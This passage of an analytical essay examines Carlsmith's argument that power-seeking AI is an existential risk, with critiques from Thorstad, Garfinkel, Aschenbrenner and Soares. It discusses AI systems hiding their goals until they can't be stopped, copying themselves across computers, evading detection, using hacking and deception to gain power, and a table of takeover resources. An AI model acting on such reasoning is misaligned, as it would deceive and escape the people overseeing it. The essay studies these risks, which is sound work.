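Here V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted as well as possible, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible sets of rewards. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that if we shuffle the rewards among the states, a state with more options ranks above one with fewer options at least as often as it ranks below it. An agent that is shut down has only one option forever, so avoiding shutdown is better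 under most shuffles.

A simplified case shows where "most" comes from. Suppose a patient agent can stay in room A, stay in room B or shut down, and these are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders. With 99 rooms, it would be worth the most in 1% of the orders.

Thorstad's main objection is that developers don't choose an order at random. He could do many terrible things to an old lady trying to cross the road and only a few kind ones, but the length of the first list doesn't make him more likely to do something on it. Garfinkel had made a similar point in his review, using the example of a toy car that can either leave its engine off or turn it on and then choose among many speeds. Turning the engine on opens up far more possible futures, but trainers could easily teach the car to leave it off by giving negative feedback whenever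 it turned the engine on, and adding a thousand more speeds wouldn't make this harder.

Thorstad's 2026 paper adds a trick called Dreamland, in which developers replace shutdown with a huge network of harmless states. An agent there can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the rooms, so the same counting argument implies that most agents would go there. If they would, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, counting states is also weak evidence that agents would avoid shutdown.

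More broadly, Thorstad's 2024 paper argues that the theorems often prove something other than the strong claim, such as that agents will keep their options open. It also objects that they model agents clever enough to overpower humanity using simple forms of reward learning, give them little moral understanding or motivation, and assume almost nothing about the people who design them. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to investigate agents whose desires are randomly selected. As Thorstad reads the results, such agents would tend to keep their options open, protect their current goals and leave less to chance, which falls well short of seizing power from everyone. Getting rid of humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

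These objections seriously weaken the theorems as evidence for the strong claim. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, since he mentioned an early version of Turner's result only in a footnote. His argument starts from systems that are already misaligned, so it depends more on how badly misaligned they would be.

### How misaligned would a system have to be?

Thorstad grants that developers will probably deploy systems that are misaligned to some degree. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would count. To seek catastrophic amounts of power, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their loss. Known failures are much milder. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful,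 it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects mistakes like this to become rarer as systems learn from broader experience.

Thorstad also tried an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this. It refused and explained why giving people tumours would be wrong.

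This is good evidence that language models can understand an instruction better than the literal-minded machines in older stories, but weak evidence about what they would do with power. A person who intended to deceive could give the same answer as GPT-4o. Carlsmith had already written in 2021 that he expected advanced systems to understand what people want, and that the hard part would be getting them to want it too.

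Garfinkel found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of Carlsmith's report. He imagined trainers who punish a system for anything close to violence and for using a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, and when the system moves to a new building, it sometimes walks through fire exits but is still never violent. It is misaligned without being power-hungry, and Garfinkel couldn't see why such cases should be rare.

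Garfinkel also found the evidence from human behaviour unconvincing. Violence often paid off for our ancestors, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder and could regularly reward it for letting people switch it off. Even with our violent history, most people treat murder as off limits. An AI assistant that tried to conquer the world would be behaving very differently from anything its trainers had rewarded. Garfinkel compared this to exploding trousers, which someone could make by putting gunpowder in the pockets, but which no sensible way of making trousers would produce by accident. He thought it an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or more like a plane crash, which engineers have to work hard to prevent.

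Carlsmith agreed that a system that ignores a rule about doors doesn't thereby have much use for power, and that it might be better to ask directly whether a system would seek power than to ask first whether it was misaligned at all. He also agreed that training a strong dislike of power-seeking might work, even if a system's other goals were imperfect. But he worried less about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about systems hiding their goals. A system trained to do science might come to want scientific knowledge above all, realise that people would stop it if it hurt anyone to get it, and behave well until they could no longer stop it. By rewarding its good behaviour, its trainers would also be rewarding the scheming behind it.

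This answers the point about trousers, because good behaviour in training would no longer show that the system was safe. But Carlsmith called it "a pretty specific kind of story". It also requires a kind of patience that Aschenbrenner thought would be hard to build, so it fits a highly capable planner better than a system near the bottom of the APS range.

### Carlsmith's reformulations

By 2024, Carlsmith had changed how he presented the argument. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he observed that people who argue for AI risk rarely examine the trade-offs facing a system that isn't yet overwhelmingly powerful, and called his own report "somewhat guilty" of this. A commenter charged that the report had ignored costs and benefits altogether, but withdrew the charge after Carlsmith pointed to passages such as the one about Bob the contractor. Carlsmith still conceded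 that the discussion of instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of the report. It concerned inputs that a system could receive, whereas the danger depends on the inputs it actually will receive. He said he had offered mostly a list of challenges on that question.

Carlsmith's new framework lists what has to be true before a system would rationally try to take over. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he applies nearly the same list to all "rogue" behaviour, meaning attempts to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways.

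| Conditions | What the system needs | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | It can plan, its plans drive its behaviour in this case, it sticks to them, and it considers plans for gaining power | A person resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't |
| Motivation | It cares about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it | It has ten minutes to finish a coding task |
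| Incentives | Its best plan for gaining power looks better to it than its best alternative | An employee could steal from the company but would rather keep the job |

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet or nearly meet the agency and motivation conditions, because companies want AI that can run an experiment or a business. He is less sure how far ahead these systems will plan, since many useful tasks are short and few customers need an AI system with goals for the distant future.

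The incentive conditions depend on several things at once. In his example, an employee thinks she has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company. Her choice depends on how happy she is with her job, how much she wants the money if she must spend the rest of her life on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. The earlier formula can account for all of these. If a system's reluctance to deceive people lowers the value of a successful takeover from 1 to 0.8, while the other values stay at 0.6 and 0, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%, rather than 60%. Developers can therefore make a system safer by changing what it wants, what it is able to do, or both.

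This also explains why earlier writers could skip most of these details. They often assumed a superintelligence that could take over very easily and in many ways. It wouldn't need to worry about failure, and if it had a rule against killing or lying, it could probably find a route that didn't break the rule. Even a slight benefit could then be reason enough to take over. Bostrom described an AI system that has the goal of making a single paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith pointed out that this plan would look much less appealing if there were even a 1% chance that the attempt would end with someone destroying the paperclip.

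Carlsmith's essays don't settle how much real systems would gain from cooperation, and readers of the 2024 essay disagreed about it. One argued that an AI system could get rich lawfully by selling its labour, so war might not be worth it even if the system could win. Another thought that such systems would share almost none of our values and would see almost no value in the peaceful alternative. In the illustration, a system would need roughly a 60% chance of success on the first view and a 5% chance on the second.

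The reformulations answer the logical part of Thorstad's criticism, because Carlsmith no longer infers that a system will try to take power from the fact that power would be useful to it. But a list of conditions isn't evidence that systems will meet them. Carlsmith says that for systems that couldn't take over very easily, he doesn't know of a very clean argument for expecting problematic power-seeking, only challenges that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. This is a serious concession, because the argument was meant to work without superintelligence and the APS definition includes many systems that couldn't take over easily.

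Thorstad's objections are good reasons to lower Carlsmith's original estimate of the probability of disempowerment, but they don't show by how much, and they don't bring it close to zero. Thorstad asks for an argument that a wide range of agents would *probably* seek catastrophic amounts of power, while Carlsmith's estimate requires disempowerment in only about 54 of 1,000 possible futures.

Doubts about whether systems would seek much power at all should mostly lower the probabilities we give to Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. The probability of Disempowerment is conditional on misaligned systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. The remaining doubts are about whether they would go much further, or whether enough other systems would join in.

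Carlsmith's 2025 essay adds a condition to the second possibility. If no system can take over alone and the systems aren't working together, then all the systems that matter have to go rogue independently within a fairly short period. Otherwise people have time to deal with one before the next begins.

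## How many limited systems could disempower humanity together

An AI system that takes only a little power can't disempower humanity by itself, but thousands of such systems might do it together. Carlsmith's premises allow for this. High-impact failures requires AI systems to cause a trillion dollars of damage "collectively", and Disempowerment requires their power-seeking to scale "in aggregate". One system might steal money, another might get control of a company, and a third might copy itself onto computers around the world, without any of them knowing about the others. Together they could make the Disempowerment premise true, even if none of them aimed for the catastrophic amounts of power that Thorstad discusses.

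The people who deploy these systems might each take a risk that looks small. Carlsmith compares them to carbon emitters, who each add very little to a problem that is large in total. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that companies deploy 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.5% chance of seeking power in a harmful way. The chance that none of them does so is:

0.995^1000 ≈ 0.7%

On average, five of them would. Yet every company could truthfully say that its own system was 99.5% likely to be fine.

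Five failures among a thousand systems fall far short of disempowerment. People already live with constant fraud, hacking and industrial accidents without losing control of the world, because police, insurers and repair crews more or less keep up. Carlsmith therefore has to explain why power-seeking by many systems might build up faster than people can undo it.

### Five kinds of take-off

Carlsmith uses "take-off" to mean the transition from some level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. He distinguishes five kinds, which can occur together or separately.

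| Kind of take-off | What happens | How it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI reaches the higher level very quickly | It may simply continue a trend that was already steep |
| Discontinuous | AI gets there much faster than past trends would have predicted | Several companies may get there together |
| Concentrated | One actor or group, possibly a misaligned AI system, ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else | It may happen slowly |
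| Intelligence explosion | AI speeds up AI progress so much that capabilities grow explosively for a while | Many systems may contribute, without any of them improving itself |
| Recursive self-improvement | One system improves itself, then uses its new abilities to do so again | The gains may shrink each time until progress stops |

A take-off could be fast, for example, if people already have a lot of spare computing power when someone develops software that uses it well. That wouldn't require AI to improve itself, and it might not leave any company far ahead.

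Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume any of these features, and he disagrees with people who think AI is an existential risk only if take-off has some combination of them. He accepts that they could make an important difference. A very fast take-off would leave people less time to react, and a lead of a few months would matter much more. But he thinks the risk is serious even if AI improves gradually and many companies stay roughly level.

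In that case the result may be a multipolar scenario, in which many systems or actors hold comparable power, rather than a unipolar one with a single dominant actor. Carlsmith doesn't find this reassuring, because many systems could together disempower humanity even if none of them were dominant.

### Chimpanzees and the human position

Carlsmith writes that the human position would be "tenuous", however take-off goes, if nearly all of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and these systems were also driving and controlling most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

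The two conditions are more dangerous together than either is alone. People could switch off power-seeking systems without giving up much if those systems did little important work. If AI systems ran most laboratories and factories but had no misaligned interest in power, they would do roughly what people wanted. When both conditions hold, people depend on systems that are trying to take power from them, and those systems also produce most of the new technology that either side could use.

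Chimpanzees have lost power to humans even though no single person, company or country rules the world. Humans compete constantly and sometimes go to war, but this doesn't give chimpanzees any control over what happens to their forests. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that humans would do badly, in both power and access to resources, even if competing transformative AI systems kept a balance of power among themselves for a long time.

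The comparison is good evidence that rivalry among the strong needn't protect the weak. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will become as much stronger than people as people are than chimpanzees, since an APS system may be superior at only a few tasks. Humans will also begin any competition with AI in control of factories, courts and armies, which chimpanzees never had.

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment about chimpanzees to explain why people might give AI systems so much influence anyway. In it, scientists genetically engineer a species of chimpanzee much more intelligent than humans. They keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps don't care about helping people, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more of both rewards. But with the right rewards, they will design vaccines, invent clean energy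 technology, cure cancer and work out how to win elections and wars.

If the chimps could quickly design a vaccine during a new pandemic, it would be very hard to leave them in their cages. A candidate who refused their advice might lose a Senate race to one who took it, and a company that refused it might lose its customers. Even if the chimps cooperated sincerely at first, people would use them for more and more purposes, which would give them chances to seize power that they never had in the laboratory.

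The story explains well why people may use something they know is dangerous. But these chimps are far more intelligent than humans across the board, so they are closer to superintelligence than to a system that only just meets the APS threshold. An AI system that excelled only at vaccine design might be just as tempting in a pandemic, but its owners could give it a laboratory and keep it away from elections and armies. Limited systems would probably gain as much influence as the chimps only if people used many different specialized ones, each for the work it did best.

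### Eleven sources of power and their limits

A specialized system could still be very dangerous. Carlsmith mentions a hacking system that spreads copies of itself, a scientific system that designs a new virus, and a manipulative system that swings an election. But doing damage is easier than gaining power and keeping it. Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could affect whether a system succeeds, partly to show how many obstacles it could face.

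| Factor | How it could help a power-seeking system | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | The system gains new skills or improves the ones it has | It may need more computing power, more data, and trial and error in the physical world |
| Secrecy | It acts before anyone tries to stop it | Governments, banks, companies and data centres keep watch, and big laboratories and factories are hard to hide |
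| Hacking | It steals money or information, or takes over machines | It has to beat the defences of its own time, which may be much better than those of 2021 |
| Computing power | It runs faster, makes more copies of itself or trains new systems | Other people want the same chips, and new chip factories are slow to build and cost billions of dollars |
| Money | It buys what it can't make or steal | How much it can get depends on where it starts, what it can do and who competes with it |
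| Automated infrastructure | It controls factories, vehicles, power grids or weapons directly | It will find infrastructure that needs human workers much harder to control |
| Human labour | It pays, persuades, deceives or threatens people into working for it | It depends on how easily it can get people to cooperate |
| Social influence | It sways politics, courts, research or particular leaders | Carlsmith names no specific limit |
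| Technology development | It invents better computers, manufacturing or weapons | Some research needs laboratories, workers, experiments and a lot of time |
| Coordination | Its copies share information better than human groups do, or it cooperates with systems that have other goals | Carlsmith names no specific limit |
| Destructive capacity | It threatens people or kills them | Humans would have advantages too, since most of the world's infrastructure is designed for their use |

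Carlsmith concedes that a system that beats the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, won't necessarily beat the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, including aligned AI. It might write better attack code than any hacker and still fail to rob a bank that has 500 security staff, good defensive software and the ability to disconnect its servers. Carlsmith's capability test compares a system with the best individual humans, so passing it, even easily, doesn't show that the system could beat such an organisation.

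These sources of power can reinforce each other. A system could use stolen money to rent computing power, run more copies of itself, and have the copies steal more money. But each step gives people another chance to notice, and a specialized system will eventually need something done that it can't do itself. For example, a system that is brilliant at hacking but has no talent for engineering would need people or other AI systems to build things for it.

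Having many systems helps get around some of these limits. A bank can investigate one suspicious account much more thoroughly than ten thousand, and systems with different skills might trade with each other. But power-seeking systems would also compete, because they would often want the same money and chips. In his 2025 essay on when to worry about power-seeking, Carlsmith points out that even identical copies of a system might not cooperate, since each might want power only for itself and people might monitor messages between them.

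Carlsmith also thinks a misaligned system might not use every method on the list. Training might make it unwilling to hurt people directly, even if it still sought power in other ways. It might gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. He also warns against assuming that a system with better-than-human abilities can do anything physically possible.

### Would rivals keep AI systems in check?

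In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner expected competition to stop AI systems from taking over, much as it stops people, unless one system suddenly shot ahead of the rest. He described human society as a collection of "depraved agents" who keep each other in check. He described China as a very misaligned agent that probably seeks power, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but he expected competition to keep agents like this under control. Amazon also has great power and goals that differ from everyone else's, yet he thought society more or less gets it to do useful things.

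Carlsmith replied that he was worried about misaligned systems in general becoming more capable than humans, even if humans cooperated as well as they realistically could and used every tool they could control. He imagined a world of very powerful AI systems that each try to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. The systems are so evenly matched that none can defeat the others, but no human institution can compete with any of them, so the world ends up arranged around clicks.

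The examples of China and Amazon can't rule this out, because both are made up of people, so humans stay in power whichever country or company comes out ahead. Carlsmith notes in his 2021 report that human organisations are limited by human abilities and guided by human values, which might not be true of a company staffed entirely by AI. The examples do show that intelligence and size don't guarantee dominance when others are determined to resist. That is reassuring about a limited system acting alone, but less so about a world where most of the strongest competitors are AI systems.

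#### How humans might stay competitive

Carlsmith described two ways humans might keep up, one of which is to build aligned APS systems that can compete with the misaligned ones. He thought this would be great, but aligned systems might be slower, weaker or more expensive, a handicap researchers call an alignment tax. If the handicap is too large, the people who use aligned systems will fall behind.

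Alternatively, people might fail to build aligned APS systems but have enough other advantages to manage without them. They might have good cybersecurity, existing armies, AI tools that don't plan, and control over computing power. They might even get useful work out of misaligned systems by controlling what those systems can do and what they gain by cooperating. Carlsmith called this approach "a temporary fix if it works at all", because the misaligned systems would keep improving. He thought his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner was about how much these advantages would help.

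Aschenbrenner expected AI defences to help a lot in protecting people from dangerous AI systems. He thought that by the time such systems appeared, the world would already be full of language models and specialised AI, including very good cyber-defence. He also thought that even if alignment was hard, it wouldn't be very hard to tell one AI system to fight another, for example by countering its disinformation or blocking its attacks.

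Carlsmith wasn't convinced, because a system that plans and understands power might well beat simpler tools at science, strategy or persuasion, and attackers might have an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity. But he admitted that planning and strategic awareness might not give a system much of an advantage, and said it would be a big comfort if they didn't. Owners who set one misaligned system against another would still have to stop their own system from seizing power, which is very close to the original alignment problem. They would need it to be strong enough to defeat the other system, but the stronger they made it, the more dangerous it would be to them.

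#### Computing power

Aschenbrenner thought computing power would be particularly easy to control, because it depends on physical equipment. If a rogue system started causing havoc, the US Navy could stop new shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy the system's data centres. A system would need a large share of the world's computing power to take over, and he saw no reason people would let it have that much.

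Carlsmith agreed that tracking computing power would help. But training a system takes much more computing power than running it afterwards, so a trained system could pose a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips. It might help make a biological weapon, for example, though it would also need access to physical equipment. It could buy computing time, steal it or persuade people to provide it. It might also be working for a respectable company or a government, which would make an attack on its data centre politically damaging.

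Aschenbrenner's plan works best if people know which system to stop and where it is running. It would work less well against thousands of systems spread across data centres that hospitals, banks and governments also use. Still, weaker systems should be less able to hide or to make their own software more efficient. Controlling computing power might therefore work quite well against systems near the APS threshold, even if it eventually failed against much stronger ones.

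### Would many systems fail together?

For Aschenbrenner, a fairly central question was whether all these systems would be misaligned in the same way and would deceive people together. The systems in charge of rival armies, for example, would have to behave well for years and then betray their owners together. The United States and China would have strong reasons to make sure their military AI systems defended against each other, and any system that refused to take part could expose the others.

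Carlsmith replied that systems can be misaligned at the same time without coordinating to deceive people, or cooperating at all. He found it very plausible that many would be, because their misalignment would have the same cause. If nobody has worked out how to build aligned APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. The same could happen if the only known method of alignment made systems too weak or too expensive to compete.

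A shared cause makes a huge difference to the odds. Suppose that ten companies each build a leading system, and that each system has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If the companies' failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems are misaligned is:

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006

If ten failures are independent and each has a 30% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same unsolved problem, and there is a 30% chance that nobody solves it, the chance of all ten is 30%. Carlsmith's worry therefore makes more sense than Aschenbrenner's confidence unless failures are mostly independent.

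Alignment failures are probably partly correlated across AI systems. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that copies of the same system will be very similar in how aligned they are, and that companies with similar training methods may produce similar problems. But if one company uses notably different methods, its system is more likely to remain aligned when a rival's system goes rogue. Variety among developers could therefore make humanity safer, if the alternatives are good enough to compete.

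Misaligned systems may seek power at different times, which would let people deal with them one by one. But Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that he didn't expect people to undo every power grab short of a takeover. An AI system might escape, copy itself across the internet, quietly make money for years, and become one of many problems the world lives with. If people leave enough of these cases unresolved, power can gradually pass to AI systems.

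Carlsmith found some comfort in a world with many competing systems. He expected humans and moderately powerful misaligned AI systems to bargain and trade in complicated ways, and didn't expect all AI systems to unite against humanity. Humans might then find allies, or reward one system for reporting on another, though he considered this, too, a temporary fix.

In his 2025 essay, he hopes that the world can avoid domination by a single superintelligent agent, but this hope depends heavily on other powerful AI systems that can restrain it, and those systems are also a danger. A system meant to report another's bad behaviour might approve it instead, or the guard systems might each stop working for humans for their own reasons.

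This is less of a problem if the dangerous system is weaker. People can then rely more on safeguards that are unlikely to help AI systems take power: human staff, ordinary security software whose workings they can check, and AI that doesn't plan or that pursues only its immediate task.

### Aligned AI and power that people give away

Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who also reviewed Carlsmith's draft, wanted him to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems. This is a good criticism. The High-impact failures premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways, but Carlsmith calls the human position tenuous when *nearly all* of the most capable systems do. Many possible futures fall between these two cases. Even if aligned systems are much harder to build, as the Alignment difficulty premise requires, they could still outnumber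 misaligned ones because careful developers made the effort.

What happens in those futures depends partly on the alignment tax. Suppose that humans and aligned AI systems start with 90% of the world's resources and misaligned systems with 10%, and that nobody manages to take anything from the other side. If aligned resources grow at a rate a each year and misaligned resources at a rate m, the misaligned side catches up after:

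ln(9) / ln((1 + m) / (1 + a)) years

If the aligned side grows by 10% a year and the misaligned side by 30%, this takes about 13 years. If the misaligned side grows by only 12%, it takes about 122 years. Carlsmith's forecast ends in 2070, and human advantages could easily last beyond that if the alignment tax is small, even if he is right that they are temporary. People would also have time to find better alignment methods or shut down some of the misaligned systems.

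Levinstein also wanted more discussion of the advantages humans have apart from intelligence. Humans start with nearly all the property, legal authority and weapons. A rogue AI system would have to take these, earn them or do without them.

But people might also give power away to AI systems, another possibility that Levinstein thought Carlsmith should discuss more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could happen. Companies first use AI for emails and paperwork, then let it run projects, departments and whole supply chains. No manager intends to surrender authority, but a company that keeps humans in charge loses money to faster competitors. Eventually people forget how to do the work themselves, and switching off the AI would take away their livelihoods. Governments may find it equally hard to remove AI from their armed forces without endangering their countries.

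People could lose most of their power this way without any AI system trying to take it. That would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't satisfy Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, which requires misaligned power-seeking to be the cause. It would if the systems had deceived people into handing over control or later used their positions to take more.

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, treats the power AI systems are given and the power they take as two ends of a spectrum. AI systems can more easily sabotage a company's cybersecurity if they already do most of its security work, and can more easily threaten people with violence if they already run the army and the police. The more power people hand over, the less capable a system has to be to take the rest. A system that manages a company's payments doesn't need to be a brilliant hacker to steal from it, and one that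 manages a data centre doesn't need to break in.

Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly on an empirical question, which is whether humans, helped by the AI they can control, can keep up with the AI they can't as AI improves. It would help to measure how much performance developers give up to make a system aligned, how well simpler AI tools defend against systems that plan, and how often systems from different companies fail in the same way. Neither had much evidence of this kind in 2021. Aschenbrenner gave Disempowerment a probability of about 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. Aschenbrenner's estimate mostly counted only cases in which the loss of power would be catastrophic.

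## Whether humans could recover control

Carlsmith thought humans would probably avoid losing power permanently, even after misaligned AI systems had done more than a trillion dollars of damage. He put the chance of disempowerment at that point at 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that humans avoid it. His estimates imply that about 135 of every 1,000 possible futures reach that level of damage, and that humans avoid disempowerment in about 81 of those.

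### The reasons behind the 40%

Carlsmith puts the probability below half mainly because a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, could occur without ending human control. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which did not end human control, cost about $770 billion by the figure he cites.

Financial damage is also a poor measure of lost power. A system might do enormous damage by crashing a stock exchange during a botched theft, yet gain nothing. It might also gain a lot of power without causing measurable economic damage, for example by quietly building up controlling stakes in several chip companies.

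He didn't go much lower than 40% because that estimate assumes things have already gone very badly. He expected a good number of smaller failures to come first and warn people, which is partly why he gave the High-impact failures premise only 65%. If the trillion-dollar damage happens anyway, people have seen those warnings and haven't responded well enough. Anyone who finds early warnings reassuring should therefore mostly lower the probability of High-impact failures. Lowering Disempowerment by as much for the same reason would count the warnings twice.

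### How correction works

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that a system is seeking power in a misaligned way and preventing it from gaining or keeping that power. After a serious incident, people may also change the conditions that allowed it.

| Step | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A lab notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet | A system works through a shell company or pretends to be a person |
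| Containment | The lab shuts the system down | The system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers |
| Wider response | A company recalls one product | Rival governments have to agree to ban something that all of them find useful |

Containing a system that copies itself is a race. Suppose that its copies increase by a fraction g each week, and that people then find and delete a fraction d of them. The number of copies is multiplied each week by:

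(1 + g) × (1 − d)

If the number of copies grows by a fraction g each week and people delete a fraction d of them, the number falls only if d is greater than g / (1 + g). People would have to delete more than half of the copies each week if the number doubles weekly, but only a little over 9% if it grows by 10% a week. A less capable system is likely to spread more slowly and hide less well, both of which make it easier for people to reduce the number of copies.

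Carlsmith expected that after a serious incident, companies would recall products and tighten their safety standards, and governments would pass laws and sign treaties. He thought a frightening enough failure might lead to a worldwide ban on certain systems, though such a ban would seem out of the question today. He saw some precedent for this. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large, perhaps excessive, reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely left human cloning alone for ethical reasons.

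These responses could begin long before a trillion-dollar failure. A warning shot is misaligned power-seeking by a system weak enough for people to catch and correct. The system might lie to its developers, break out of a contained environment or get hold of resources without permission. Developers can also try to provoke such behaviour in a setting they are confident they can control. Carlsmith thought early warning shots were better than late ones, because weaker systems are easier to stop and researchers have more time to learn from them. But he didn't count every error as a warning shot. When GPT-3 gives someone false information, we learn little about whether a later system will behave well in tests while planning to seize power afterwards.

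An anonymous computer scientist who reviewed Carlsmith's draft suggested that human misuse of AI could also serve as a warning and prompt the same kinds of response. If criminals use AI to rob a bank and the bank improves its defences, the bank also becomes harder for a misaligned system to rob.

### How correction can fail

Developers may fix the behaviour they saw without fixing its cause. Suppose a system tells 100 lies a month and its testers catch 80. They penalise it for every lie they catch, and after a while they catch none. They can't tell from these results whether the system has stopped lying or still tells the 20 lies a month that they never noticed.

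Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, imagined an extreme version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Developers find their system planning to kill everyone, and they retrain it until it no longer appears to be doing so. Carlsmith replied that such a blatant discovery would cause much more alarm, but he was less sure how people would react to subtler signs.

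More capable systems may also fail less visibly, because they can better predict what people want to see and which attempts at gaining power people will notice. As visible failures become rarer, developers may conclude that the early ones came from low intelligence and that greater intelligence has fixed the problem. In a footnote, Carlsmith considers the possibility that there will be hardly any period of open misbehaviour, because a system may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as to see what would happen if it were caught.

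This worry is weaker for systems near the capability threshold. A brilliant hacker can be bad at guessing what will make an auditor suspicious, and a narrow AI system may have the same weakness. Still, a system doesn't need to be superintelligent to suspect that it is being tested, as AISI found with Claude Mythos 5.2.

People may keep using power-seeking systems even when they understand the danger. Carlsmith found it plausible that nearly every responsible company and government would eventually know that certain systems were prone to seek power, and that others would use them regardless. The careful ones would then have to keep up with those others. The alignment tax, meaning the extra work or lost performance involved in making a system aligned, would also hold back anyone who relied on aligned systems to catch misaligned ones.

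Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at high levels by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. He admits the comparison is imperfect because harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it. Another anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, thought it misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. This objection is good while only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI, but it gets weaker if the technology spreads.

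The last way correction can fail is the hardest to guard against. A system with long-term goals may behave well for years after people start using it because grabbing power isn't yet worth the risk, then attempt a takeover when circumstances change. In the earlier illustration, a system that valued cooperation at 0.6 would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 60%. If its chance is 20%, it cooperates. But if other systems then cause so much disruption that cooperation is worth only 0.3 to it and its chance of success rises to 40%, it has a reason to attempt a takeover, even though its goals and abilities haven't changed.

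A trillion-dollar disaster could push many systems over this line at once, which is a better reason to fear escalation than the size of the damage. The systems wouldn't need to be superintelligent, but they would need goals that extend years into the future, and Carlsmith doubts that many useful tasks will require such goals.

### Failures both alarming and correctable

Soares had a more basic doubt about warning shots, because he thought few AI systems would ever be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If AI passes through that range of capability quickly, the first failure large enough to shock the world may also kill everyone.

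He expected this because small improvements in the quality of thinking can have very large effects. He could do many things with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Similarly, someone who gets 90% of the way to designing a deadly nanomachine doesn't have a machine that is 90% as deadly. He suggested that developers might spend a long time taking an AI system from the level of a rat to that of a monkey in some field, then take it past the dangerous level in a weekend.

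Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing but not the one with nanomachines, because a technology can start working and still be very bad at first. The first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. But he was sympathetic to the general point and had been considering changing his Disempowerment figure to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and total loss of power.

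The effect on that figure is easy to work out in a simplified case. Suppose a share b of trillion-dollar failures come from systems within the correctable range, that people recover from a fraction r of those, and that they never recover from the rest. Then:

P(Disempowerment) = 1 − b × r

| Illustrative case | Share within the range (b) | Recovery within it (r) | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
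| Wide range, fairly good response | 90% | 67% | 40% |
| Narrow range, same response | 20% | 67% | 87% |
| Narrow range, poor response | 20% | 25% | 95% |

The first row matches Carlsmith's 40% and the last matches the quick estimate Soares gave for this premise, though neither man derived his figure this way. The second row differs from the first only in the width of the range, but its probability is more than twice as high.

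Neel Nanda, another reviewer, thought Carlsmith should have made warning shots a separate variable. That would have helped show whether people who disagree about Disempowerment disagree about how AI will improve or about how governments will behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also reviewed the draft, was pessimistic about both. He thought a lot of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, and that there were many ways the world could fail to get suitable ones.

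How narrow the range is depends heavily on which systems we have in mind. Soares was thinking of AI that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. Instead of the definition of an APS system, he used his own idea of a "scary" system, one capable of long and deep chains of thought, and admitted that this might explain some of the disagreement. A system that can wreck financial markets but needs human workers to run its factories is well inside the correctable range. His argument works for such systems only if much stronger ones follow before people have time to respond.

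### Would societies respond?

Soares also expected people to fail to act on any warning they got. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and predicted that the world still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it more dangerous. He considered the benefits of that research very doubtful, and its defenders were a handful of academics, whereas advanced AI would bring large and obvious benefits and some of the world's richest companies would defend it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling.

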